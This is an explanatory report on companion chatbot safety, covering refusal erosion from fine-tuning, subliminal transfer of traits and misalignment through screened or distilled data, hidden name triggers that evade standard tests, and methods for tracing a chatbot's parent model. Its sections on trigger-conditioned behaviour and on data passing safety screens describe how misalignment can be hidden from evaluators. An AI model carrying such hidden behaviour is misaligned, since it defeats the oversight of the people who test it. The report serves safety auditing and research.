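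This is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the fall, particularly for villains, whose theatrical replies are the most likely to confuse such a judge, but it doesn't account for the whole fall. AdvBench consists of requests for harmful help, not romance, so a model's willingness to write lawful adult scenes should not affect the result much. Working instructions are also just as dangerous in a character's voice. Qi and colleagues graded how harmful the answers were, not whether they contained a refusal, and still found that training on harmless data weakened safety. Grading the 95 characters' answers in the same way would show how much of the fall was real.

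Personas can also make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared the same models with and without a persona in the prompt. At the start of a conversation, the models with a persona followed more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused more harmful requests and behaved more like the models without a persona. A single refusal rate would hide much of this, because extra refusals of harmless requests can offset fewer refusals of harmful ones.

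*CompanionSafe* (2026) judges whole dialogues instead of counting refusals. A judge model labels a dialogue unsafe if the character's replies contain a specified kind of harm, so a character can stay menacing and still pass. The user's messages never count as violations, and a later safe reply does not cancel an unsafe one. Because longer dialogues give a character more chances to fail, the paper's results are not directly comparable with attack success rates on single requests or unsafe-response rates from live platforms.

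## Traits passed on through data from other models and users

A companion chatbot's lineage leaves out some of the models that shaped it, because developers often train one model on the output of another. This can pass on unwanted traits along with useful skills.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the developer uses supervised fine-tuning to train the student on text the teacher wrote. The student can also learn from the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Training on generated dialogue applies the simplest form to conversation. A model writes the replies, or both sides of the chat, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the result.

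Companion developers have good reasons to use both distillation and generated dialogue. Distillation gives a small, cheap model some of the skill of a large one, which is roughly how Meta used its undeployed 405-billion-weight models. Generated dialogue gives developers training conversations in the tone they want, without using anyone's private chats.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from data that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with open models:

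1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student is a copy of the same model without the prompt about the animal.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

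When the animal was the wolf, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. At the most effective LoRA size, this rose to 50.4% when fine-tuning and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt, and to 97.9% when both used a ChatGPT system prompt.

The theoretical argument depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For an input x, let J(x) be the matrix that turns a small change in weights into a change in output, so the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

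η · E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] · Δ, where η is the step size and E is the average over the training inputs.

Multiplying this by Δ shows how far the student moves in the teacher's direction:

η · E[‖J(x)Δ‖²].

A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs on the training inputs differ, even if those inputs are only lists of numbers. If a small training step gave the teacher a preference for wolves, the student's step also moves it towards that preference. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer guarantees that it moves towards the teacher.

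*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first training step, while real fine-tuning takes many. Experiments on models' internals suggest that something similar happens over a full training run. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompt about the animal shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction and that the student learns a similar shift from the numbers. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

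The numbers seem to carry quirks of the particular model rather than meaning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaning.

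### How much shared lineage matters

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how closely related the teacher and student have to be for a trait to pass between them. It used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the median rise when it did.

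| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

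Traits can therefore pass through generated text between models built on different bases, but transfer is much stronger when the base is shared. Developers have more reason to worry about hidden traits when they fine-tune on text from a model closely related to their own than on text from an unrelated one.

Using a teacher with a different base model offers less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that sharing a base model did not consistently strengthen transfer in this setting, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Some of this transfer was not really hidden, because the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for animal names. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost none of the preference passed to the student once the team excluded those names from training.

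Subliminal learning is also fragile. In Nief and colleagues' Qwen model, the 50.4% figure fell to 12.9% when they tested it without the system prompt used in fine-tuning. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned every weight instead of using LoRA, although Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in a very small model. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe brought the 8-billion-weight version close to a 100% preference for some animals. A developer who finds no transfer in one configuration has therefore not ruled it out in another.

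### From favourite animals to harmful advice

The process that passes on a harmless love of wolves can also transmit dangerous behaviour. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned assistants to give bad answers on one narrow kind of question, such as medical advice. Each then became the teacher for a fresh copy of the original assistant. The training prompts were harmless, and another model removed any teacher replies that still looked misaligned.

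For Llama-3.1-8B, the original assistant gave misaligned answers to the researchers' medical and sports questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the teachers. Students fine-tuned on the teachers' screened replies reached 57.6%. Students trained on screened solutions to mathematics problems reached only 25.6%, despite having over six times as many examples. Screening the replies one by one therefore missed most of the misalignment, and the subject of the data affected how much the students picked up.

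Misalignment also spread when the students wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored it. Those students reached a misalignment rate of 67.2% on the everyday prompts. The final rate was about the same when the team removed misaligned replies before the student could learn from them.

Teachers can pass on good behaviour in the same way. With every training method Askin and colleagues tried, an aligned teacher returned misaligned students to nearly their original rates of misalignment. A companion developer should therefore know how a teacher behaves, as well as what its training examples contain. However, these students shared a starting model with their teachers, and none of the tests covered companion conversation.

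### Distilling safety from SafeLM

Shang and colleagues made SafeLM, which resists erosion but has poor general ability, the teacher for the more capable SmolLM2-1.7B.

The student writes a reply to a prompt from SafeLM's safety data. At each position l in that reply, the student gives the possible next tokens probabilities p_l and the teacher gives them q_l. Training minimises

Σ_l KL(p_l ‖ q_l), where KL is the same measure of distance as in the penalty for drifting.

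The team calculated this only over the tokens to which the student assigned the highest probability. They gave it a weight of 0.7 and used the remaining 0.3 for ordinary training on instructions, to preserve the student's abilities. After the usual safety post-training, they fine-tuned each model on school arithmetic. The table gives average attack success rates and ability scores on the same tests as in the earlier comparison of SafeLM with SmolLM2.

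| Training | Before arithmetic | After arithmetic | Rise in points | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| SafeLM correcting the student's replies | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |
| SafeLM's own replies as training text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.51% |
| Ordinary safety-trained teacher correcting the student's replies | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.12% |
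| SafeLM itself | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.42% |

The student kept its own ability and gained much of SafeLM's resistance to erosion. Both the teacher and the method mattered, because an ordinary teacher gave no lasting benefit and neither did training on text SafeLM had written. All the models looked safe before the arithmetic, so a test at that stage would not have identified the best one.

The student's own replies probably matter because they contain its own mistakes. If the student starts to comply with 3% of harmful requests and the teacher with 0.1%, ten thousand replies by the student would include about 300 bad openings for the teacher to correct, and ten thousand by the teacher about ten. A student trained on the teacher's text would see many good refusals but learn little about how to recover after starting badly. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of using the student's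 replies, because the version trained on the teacher's text also measured the distance in the opposite direction, KL(q_l ‖ p_l).

The method also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. After arithmetic training, Llama-3.2-3B had an attack success rate of 11.57%, compared with 18.74% for ordinary safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 11.86% and 16.66%. The teacher and these students tokenize text differently, so the team had to match their tokens first. A cruder matching method left the 3B model at 23.58%, worse than ordinary safety training.

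The protection has limits that matter for a sexual or romantic product. Shang and colleagues' harsher test mixes unsafe examples into the arithmetic data. When a tenth of the data was unsafe, the SmolLM2 student complied with 51.0% of harmful questions, compared with 57.4% for ordinary safety training. When a fifth was unsafe, there was no longer an advantage. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pre-trained teacher available and did not fine-tune any student on companion dialogue.

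### When screening and dilution fail

The usual defences against bad training data are to screen it out or dilute it with good data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate stress test in which training data passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned. Most of this data was fiction and role-play, which also make up much of a companion dataset. However, it came from repeated attempts to defeat that particular screen, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary role-play causes harm.

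Harm from training on fiction is hard to measure. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a model that answered ordinary questions in a fictional style after being fine-tuned on stories. An automated judge often marked those answers as misaligned, so some apparent harm from role-play data may just be style.

Adding clean data can also make a student more likely to pick up a teacher's trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number lists from a teacher instructed to answer in German. A user called Michael had requested every list. The student never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 clean lists requested by other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, but not for anyone else.

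They explain this with a regression model, which a simplified version illustrates. Suppose the strength of the trait is

a · task + b · trigger,

where "task" is 1 for requests to continue a list and 0 for other requests, and "trigger" is 1 when the name Michael appears. In the original data both are always 1, so training cannot tell a from b, and the model mostly links German to the task. That link has no effect on ordinary questions, where "task" is 0. The clean lists have the task but neither the name nor the trait, which pushes a towards zero and leaves b to account for the German. The name then brings out the trait on any subject.

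The effect also appeared outside languages. In one experiment with examples of gaming a test, adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model was given the instructions that had accompanied the test-gaming examples. The rate did not change under a normal assistant prompt, so a standard test would have missed the increase.

Clean data still often helps. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), 35 steps of fine-tuning on correct health data left a misaligned model with only 0.5% misalignment. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data was harmful when it closely resembled the bad data but lacked the trigger, while unrelated clean data weakened the effect. A developer therefore cannot judge a dataset only by its percentage of bad examples.

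### Users' chats as training data

Several companion companies fine-tune their models on users' conversations. These conversations include replies from an earlier version of the companion, so training on those replies is a form of distillation from that version. Hidden traits passed most easily between closely related models, and the two versions are closely related if they come from the same starting model.

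A more obvious risk comes from the visible content of the chats. Users take some conversations in sexual or abusive directions, and a model fine-tuned on the companion's replies learns to continue them in the same way. Selecting chats by engagement could make this worse. Suppose 1% of replies are explicit, the selection process keeps explicit replies 1.5 times as often as others, and each new version reproduces its training data exactly. The odds of an explicit reply then grow 1.5 times with each version, and after seven versions about 15% of replies are explicit. A screen that removed more than a third of the explicit replies each time would stop the growth. This is only an illustration, because real models do not copy their data so exactly and nobody has published the selection rate for a companion product.

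Subtler traits may also pass between versions, but this is an inference because none of the distillation experiments used companion chats. Askin and colleagues showed that a bad teacher can affect a student through screened replies, but their teachers were far worse than a typical commercial product. Clarke and colleagues used mostly artificial triggers. Companion logs might contain natural ones, since each character has its own name and description. If abusive chats cluster around a few characters, a model could learn to be abusive only when it plays those characters, and tests with any others would miss the problem.

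## Establishing which model a chatbot came from

Hidden traits pass most easily between closely related models, and some starting models keep their refusals through fine-tuning better than others. An auditor can use either finding only after establishing which model a companion chatbot came from.

A declared origin is a company's statement about the base model it started from. A documented origin is supported by records that others can check, such as configuration files or training logs. A tested origin is supported by measurements of the model's replies or weights.

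### What the records contain

Many open models have a model card, a page on Hugging Face where the uploader describes the model. The card has a field for the parent model, which the site turns into a searchable tag. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, treated this tag as the most reliable guide to a model's parent. Where it was missing, they relied on names, descriptions and similar weights. However, the tag is still only what the uploader declared.

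Licence notices sometimes reveal which model a chatbot was built on. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires products built on it to display "Built with Llama". The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for several models, only requires a notice in copies of the software, so a company that runs such a model on its own servers may not have to show users any notice.

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a product. The standard formats SPDX and CycloneDX now cover AI models. The list can include only what the people who compile it know, so it may omit the data used to build a model from another developer.

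Model cards often leave out the details that matter most for safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, searched a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face for derivatives of four small starting models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They found 2,688 tagged derivatives, kept the 1,298 whose cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model answer four yes-or-no questions about each card. They repeated the search for Llama-3.1-8B, which is closer to the size a companion company might use.

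| Does the card state … | Four small models (1,298 cards) | Llama-3.1-8B (2,322 cards) |
|---|---|---|
| the task? | 82% | 81% |
| the training method? | 82% | 90% |
| the training data? | 28% | 35% |
| any safety aim or measure? | 11% | 14% |

Only 65 cards for the small models' derivatives, about 5% of those judged, covered all four points. The full population is probably worse documented, because the keyword filter had already removed more than half of it.

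The judge checked only whether a model's card mentioned safety, not whether the statement was reassuring or true, so a "yes" on safety doesn't mean that the model is safe. One card with a safety note was for a Llama derivative whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals.

### Products with undisclosed parents

In March 2026, users of Composer 2, a programming model from the company Cursor, noticed references to Moonshot's Kimi. Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor later published its training recipe, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for the next version, Composer 2.5, as undisclosed.

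Computing power is a poor measure of influence on a model's safety. Fine-tuning Llama on 1,600 everyday examples took very little computing power but was enough to erode its refusals. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and VentureBeat argued that the base therefore matters less than people think. That share doesn't show how much the base affects Composer 2's safety.

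Other cases came to light through technical details. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a Chinese article on models built on Chinese foundations, describes two:

- The Japanese company Rakuten presented Rakuten AI 3.0 in March as Japan's largest high-performance model. Within hours, developers found DeepSeek named as the model type in its configuration file.
- The Saudi company HUMAIN launched HUMAIN M3 in September as a "100% Saudi" model. Commenters were sceptical, and its size exactly matched that of the Chinese model MiniMax M3: 428 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time. The man who had announced it then acknowledged that it was based on MiniMax M3.

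HUMAIN says it trained the model further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text (Liu, 2026, *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*).

People identified the base models of these products without needing a statistical test, but none of the products is a companion chatbot. Companion apps usually keep their weights and configuration files private, so users have fewer clues about the base model.

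Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't reliably establish where it came from. A persona prompt can give it any name, and a model trained on another model's replies may have learned to use that model's name. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending Claude more than 35 million user inputs between them and training on the answers. If the accusation is true, their models could sound like Claude without containing any of its weights.

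### Testing a model's next word

Fine-tuned models tend to keep many of their parent models' behaviors, and Nikolić and colleagues' test relies on this. The tester only needs to send text to each model and read the replies.

1. **Choose prompts.** Language models write unfinished sentences of five to twenty words with an unpredictable next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it in the same way.
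2. **Compare the suspect with the candidate parent.** The tester sends both models the same T prompts and records the first token of each reply. The match rate μ is the share of prompts on which the two tokens are the same.
3. **Compare the suspect with controls.** The tester repeats this with m models that do similar work but are not the suspect's ancestors. Their match rates, μ₁ to μ_m, show how much agreement to expect by coincidence.
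4. **Test each difference.** For each control, a z-test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a lead at least this large if the candidate were really no closer to the suspect than the control is.
5. **Correct for multiple tests.** The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05/(m − k + 1). This is the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The candidate counts as the parent only if every p-value is at or below its threshold.

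The standard z-test for two proportions uses

z = (μ − μ_i) / √(2μ̄(1 − μ̄)/T), where μ̄ is the average of μ and μ_i.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a companion chatbot came from a certain open model. The auditor sends 1,000 prompts to the chatbot, the suspected model and three controls. The match rates in this example are invented.

| Compared with the companion | Match rate | z | p-value | Threshold |
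|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate parent | 52% | – | – | – |
| Control A | 33% | 8.59 | under 0.000001 | 0.017 |
| Control B | 41% | 4.93 | under 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| Control C | 47% | 2.24 | 0.013 | 0.050 |

All three p-values are below their thresholds, so the auditor concludes that the candidate is the parent. With the same match rates but only 300 prompts, z for Control C would be 1.22 and its p-value 0.11, so the test would fail. Confirming a five-point lead over the closest control takes about 540 prompts.

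The calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. If Control C were a poor comparison, for instance because it was trained on very different text, the candidate could pass easily without being the parent.

### Accuracy and cost

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with 30 million to 4 billion weights. Precision, the share of claimed parents that were correct, was 90–95% with 3,000 prompts per model. Recall, the share of real parent–child pairs that the test found, was 80–90%. When the tester chose one candidate parent in advance, precision was close to 100%.

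Testing with more prompts identified more real pairs but also more false ones. On the collection of smaller models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A large sample can detect slight similarities, some of which come from similar training data.

The choice of controls mattered even more. Using only four random controls reduced precision to 55% on the collection of larger, general-purpose models and to under 10% on the more varied collection of small models. Someone auditing a companion chatbot should therefore include other role-play models among the controls, because any two role-play models may share traits that a general assistant lacks.

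The team also reduced the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500 with little loss of accuracy. It chose each prompt from 64 candidates, keeping the one that best separated the known models. After this selection, the p-values no longer have their usual guarantee. Even 500 messages could exceed the limits of a free companion account.

### Comparing decisions instead of words

A more serious problem is that companion apps wrap each message in a chat format and a persona prompt. The next-word test works best when a model simply continues the text it receives, but with this wrapping, the reply to an unfinished sentence may begin with a greeting or a stage direction.

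Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, measured how much the format of the text affects such tests. They scored tests by AUC, the probability that a related pair of models gets a higher score than an unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Next-word matching scored 0.988 when every model received plain text, but 0.556 when each model received text in its usual format. The second figure may understate how well Nikolić and colleagues' full method works, because Zhang and colleagues used the match rate alone, without comparing it to the controls. If a chat format lowers a suspect's match rate with every model, it would affect a test that compares those rates less than a test that uses one rate alone.

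Their own method, Stemma, compares the answers models choose on multiple-choice questions. The name comes from manuscript studies, where scholars trace copies through inherited variants. Stemma similarly looks for inherited mistakes.

1. The tester asks the candidate parent 3,000 general-knowledge questions, putting the four options in four different orders each time.
2. The tester keeps questions on which the candidate picks the same wrong answer in most orders and prefers it clearly, while an unrelated model seldom picks it. Right answers are little help, because most capable models share them.
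3. The tester ranks the remaining questions and asks the suspect the best 40 in all four orders. The score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the candidate's mistakes.

In one example, the candidate was the base model Qwen-2.5-7B. Its assistant version gave the same answer as the base model on 32 of 40 random questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the assistant version matched the base model 39 times and the unrelated model did so 10 times.

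The main trial covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights.

| Test | AUC, usual formats | Related pairs found at 1% false alarms | AUC, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word matching | 0.556 | 19.4% | 0.988 |
| Stemma | 0.967 | 87.8% | 0.965 |

Zhang and colleagues also changed the system prompts, sampling settings and retrieved documents of seven assistants. Stemma had an AUC of 0.995 on the resulting 1,260 pairs, which included the unmodified models. One prompt told the model to imitate Stephen Hawking, so the result is encouraging for companion audits. However, a Hawking character would naturally answer exam questions, whereas a romance character might flirt or change the subject. Stemma counts any reply without a clear choice as a mismatch, so it could fail to link an evasive character to its parent model.

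The tester first runs a calibration round to find a question layout that the suspect answers clearly, and then needs only 160 replies for the comparison. In the trial, checking a suspect took 38 seconds on one graphics processor. The tester also needs the candidate's token probabilities, which are available for open models but not for many commercial ones.

A false-alarm rate of 1% makes matches less reliable when an auditor tests many candidates. Suppose the auditor tests a companion against 50 models, one of which is the parent. The other 49 produce about 0.49 false alarms on average, and the test finds the real parent with probability 0.878. Only about 64% of the matches would be correct (0.878 out of 1.368).

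Stemma also identifies a model's family more reliably than the particular model a developer started from. Zhang and colleagues counted a base model, its assistant version and their derivatives as related. A match with Llama 3.1 would therefore not show whether a companion developer started from the base model or the assistant version. This difference matters because only the assistant version starts with refusals that could be lost.

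### Comparing weights

Someone with access to the weights of both the chatbot and its suspected parent can compare them directly. Two models trained separately from random starting points have very different weights, even if they share an architecture. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the relative difference, ‖W_child − W_parent‖ / ‖W_parent‖, is small. Fine-tuning with LoRA is even easier to detect. LoRA adds a matrix BA to the original, so subtracting the parent's matrix from the child's gives a matrix whose rank is no higher than the rank chosen for LoRA, which would almost never happen by chance. A simple comparison can fail if someone reorders the model's internal units, which changes the positions of the weights but not the model's replies. Regulators and companies could use weight tests, but users and outside researchers usually cannot, because companion companies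 rarely release their weights.

### What can mislead the tests

Heavy retraining can remove the resemblance to the base model that every test relies on. Nikolić and colleagues note that retraining on this scale approaches the cost of building a new model, so most fine-tuners cannot afford it. Composer 2 and HUMAIN M3 show that some companies can afford it. Both would be difficult but useful test cases because their base models are now known.

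A merged model has more than one parent because a developer makes it by combining the weights of several models, often related ones with the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues included a merged model in each of their seven families, so Stemma's results partly cover this case. But a match with one parent doesn't rule out another, which may have had weaker refusals.

Distillation can make a model's replies resemble those of a teacher whose weights it does not share. A test based on replies might then misidentify the teacher as the parent. Comparing the weights would correctly show that the two models share none, but the student may still have picked up the teacher's unwanted traits from text the teacher generated.

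The test can also err if the real parent is not on the list of candidates, because it may pick the parent's closest relative instead. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, two sizes of GPT-2 gave the same next word 64% of the time, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of pre-trained models. People outside Character.AI cannot easily check whether a chatbot descends from the company's in-house Kaiju models, because they cannot query those models separately.

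An app may also use several models at once. If it uses a separate refusal model, as Chai does, one conversation can contain replies from two lineages. An auditor should run the test in several chats and treat inconsistent results as a sign that the app may be switching models.

Neither team tested a case where a company was trying to hide a model's origin. Stemma's questions come from a public exam, so a company could train its model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing attribution or enforcement on a Stemma score alone, and recommend checking it against licences, development records and other technical evidence.

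### Same parent, different safety

Even a certain match to a parent model doesn't establish how a chatbot behaves. Han and Takahashi compared seven fine-tuned models with their common parent, the assistant version of Llama-3.2-1B, on five sets of harmful requests. The fine-tuned models' safety scores ranged from 14.2 points below the parent's to 6.2 points above it. The lowest-scoring model had been trained on a content-safety dataset and had a safety note on its model card, while the highest-scoring one had no safety note.

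The parent's identity still helps an auditor decide what to test. If a companion came from the LLaMA-3-8B assistant, the auditor should try disguised harmful requests, because role-play training sharply weakened that model's refusals of them in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Whether the companion has the same weakness depends on how its developer fine-tuned it, so the auditor has to test the companion itself.

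## Testing whether a behaviour was inherited

Matching a companion chatbot to a parent model does not show whether it inherited a particular behaviour. If the companion turns ordinary chats sexual, the parent may already have done so, fine-tuning on any data might have had this effect, or the company's own data may have taught it. Separating these explanations requires changing the starting model or the data and measuring what happens.

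### From the finished product to a control model

The simplest test is to send messages to the finished product and count the harmful replies. This measures what users experience, including the effect of any filters, and it is the only test most outsiders can run. It can't show what caused the harmful replies, because it gives one rate with nothing to compare it to.

An auditor with access to the earlier models can send the same messages to every checkpoint in the lineage. In an invented example, an assistant gives explicit replies in 1% of test chats, a hobbyist's role-play version of it does so in 12%, and the companion built on that version does so in 15%. Most of the increase happened before the companion company began its work. This would be useful information for a service like Chub AI, with its many community models.

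Testing each checkpoint shows when a behaviour appeared, but not why. The hobbyist's training may have weakened refusals or introduced sexual role-play. Testers can also blame the wrong stage. With SmolLM2, they would have blamed the arithmetic training for the loss of refusals, although SafeLM kept its refusals after the same training.

The auditor can also fine-tune a control, which is another copy of the same starting model trained on neutral data. This data should match the companion data in everything except the content under test. For sexual content, the control could use role-play chats about travel or cooking, with the same number of examples, similar lengths and the same training settings. Comparing the control with the starting model shows the effect of this kind of fine-tuning in general, and comparing the companion with the control shows what the sexual or romantic content adds.

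A dataset that is neutral for one model may not be neutral for another, though. In tests by Cao and colleagues, training on school mathematics problems had little effect on most models but badly damaged OLMo's refusals. It is therefore safer to use two different neutral datasets than one.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used a stricter control in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar set of questions and answers. They then had the original model answer the same questions and fine-tuned fresh copies on those answers. The copies trained on the model's own answers complied with far fewer harmful requests than the copies trained on the datasets' answers. The copy trained on the model's own answers to Dolly's questions was slightly safer than the original after one pass through the data, but slightly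 less safe by the end of training.

Both kinds of copy went through the same software, weight compression and number of training steps, so the new answers must have caused most of the difference. A companion developer could run the same control by having the starting model write the character's side of the company's training chats.

### Crossing two models with two datasets

All these tests keep the starting model fixed, so they cannot measure inheritance, which is the effect of changing that model. A crossed design varies both the starting model and the fine-tuning data. The auditor fine-tunes each of two starting models on each of two datasets, then compares the four finished models. The rates of explicit replies in this example are invented.

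| | Neutral data | Companion data | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 9% | 8 | 9.8 |
| Model B | 4% | 30% | 26 | 10.3 |
| Gap in points | 3 | 21 | | |
| B's odds divided by A's | 4.1 | 4.3 | | |

In percentage points, the companion data seem to harm model B more than three times as much as they harm model A. Something about B appears to make it especially vulnerable to this dataset.

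Comparing odds suggests a simpler explanation. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so A's odds rise from 0.0101 to 0.0989 and B's from 0.0417 to 0.4286. The companion data multiply the odds by about ten in both models, and B's odds are about four times A's with either dataset. Separate effects of the model and the data therefore account for almost everything in the table. The same multiplication adds more percentage points to B only because B starts higher.

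The scale also affects how much of the harm an auditor attributes to the starting model. Going from A with neutral data to B with companion data adds 29 points. An auditor who changes the model first attributes 3 of those points (10%) to the model, while one who changes the data first attributes 21 (72%). On a log-odds scale, the model's share is 38% or 39%, depending on the order.

Odds are therefore often better for finding causes, but harm should be judged by percentages. Nearly a third of model B's replies are explicit after companion training, and it doesn't help a user of that product to know that the odds of an explicit reply rose by an ordinary factor.

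When Cao and colleagues trained Llama and OLMo on mathematics and programming datasets, one dataset did more damage to Llama and the other did more damage to OLMo. No change of measurement scale can remove this kind of interaction.

Small tests can also miss an interaction. With 1,000 independent test chats for each of the four models, the two odds multipliers in the example differ by a factor of 1.05, but the 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from 0.5 to 2.2. Most of the uncertainty comes from model A with neutral data, whose 1% rate is based on ten explicit replies.

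A crossed design shows that the choice between A and B matters, but not which difference between them is responsible. To attribute a behaviour to sexual text in B's pre-training corpus, for example, researchers would need two starting models that differ only in that text. Maini and colleagues came close to this for safety data by training several versions of the same model.

The companion company is best placed to run the crossed test because it has the real training chats. Outside researchers can substitute a public role-play dataset, but their result would apply to that dataset, not to the company's chats.

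### Base models need different prompts

A strict base model continues text, so it has to be tested with an unfinished text, such as the opening of a story or a chat transcript. A chat model takes dialogue in a fixed format, with markers that show who is speaking. Giving both models the same input doesn't make the comparison fair. A base model may follow a direct question with more questions, as if continuing a list. A chat model given a bare transcript may write things it would refuse to write in a conversation, because its post-training covered refusals mostly in conversations.

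An auditor should test the chat model on both plain transcripts and chats, because some of the difference between it and its base model may come from the format. As an invented example, suppose a base model continues romantic transcripts with explicit text 25% of the time, while the assistant made from it gives explicit replies in 1% of equivalent chats. If the assistant continues the plain transcripts explicitly 10% of the time, the gap shrinks from 24 points to 15 when both models are tested in the same format.

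This problem may affect Fraser and colleagues' results. The paper describes its Llama and Mistral models as instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions), but it links to the versions that Meta and Mistral released as base models. Its test counts a reply as harmful only if it gives substantial help with an unsafe request. If the starting models were base models, their harmfulness scores may have been low partly because they did not answer questions properly. Fine-tuning on questions and answers would then have raised the scores by teaching the models to answer, without eroding any refusals. Starting from base models would also explain why training on the model's own answers had so little effect.

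A crossed design largely avoids the problem because it compares only fine-tuned models. If one starting model is a base model and the other an assistant, both learn the same conversation format from the neutral data. The auditor should still check that the base model has learned to answer ordinary questions before interpreting a low rate of harmful answers as safety.

### What the test conversations should contain

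Besides requesting explicit text directly, the auditor needs to test whether a companion raises sex unprompted. This means sending ordinary messages about work, homework or a bad day and counting the chats in which the character introduces sexual content first.

Every model in the comparison should play the same characters and also answer without a persona prompt. These should include villains and the characters most common in the training chats, since a model may behave worse as some characters than as others.

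*CompanionSafe* shows how to automate long conversations. A language model creates an imaginary user from attributes such as age, mood and relationship status, then writes a short scenario and a companion character to suit that user. One model plays the user and another plays the character. The user model is told which harm is being tested and steers the conversation towards it, while the character model is given only its own description and the conversation.

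The benchmark has 1,300 of these set-ups, covering 13 kinds of harm from sexual content to manipulation, and the researchers ran each at four lengths. Averaged over ten models, the share of dialogues with an unsafe reply rose from 9.8% with one turn to 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. Short tests can also rank models wrongly. MiniMax-M3 failed less often than GLM 5.3 Flash with one turn (2.6% against 3.7%) but almost twice as often with seven (18.5% against 9.6%).

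Longer chats can have a higher failure rate even if conversations don't escalate, because every extra turn is another chance to fail. A better measure of escalation is the chance of failing at each turn among dialogues that are still safe. *CompanionSafe* reports when the first unsafe reply occurred in its seven-turn dialogues, which is enough to calculate this chance roughly.

| Turn of first unsafe reply | Share of all seven-turn dialogues | Chance per turn, if still safe |
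|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 2–3 | 11.3% | 6.1% |
| 4–5 | 7.8% | 4.7% |
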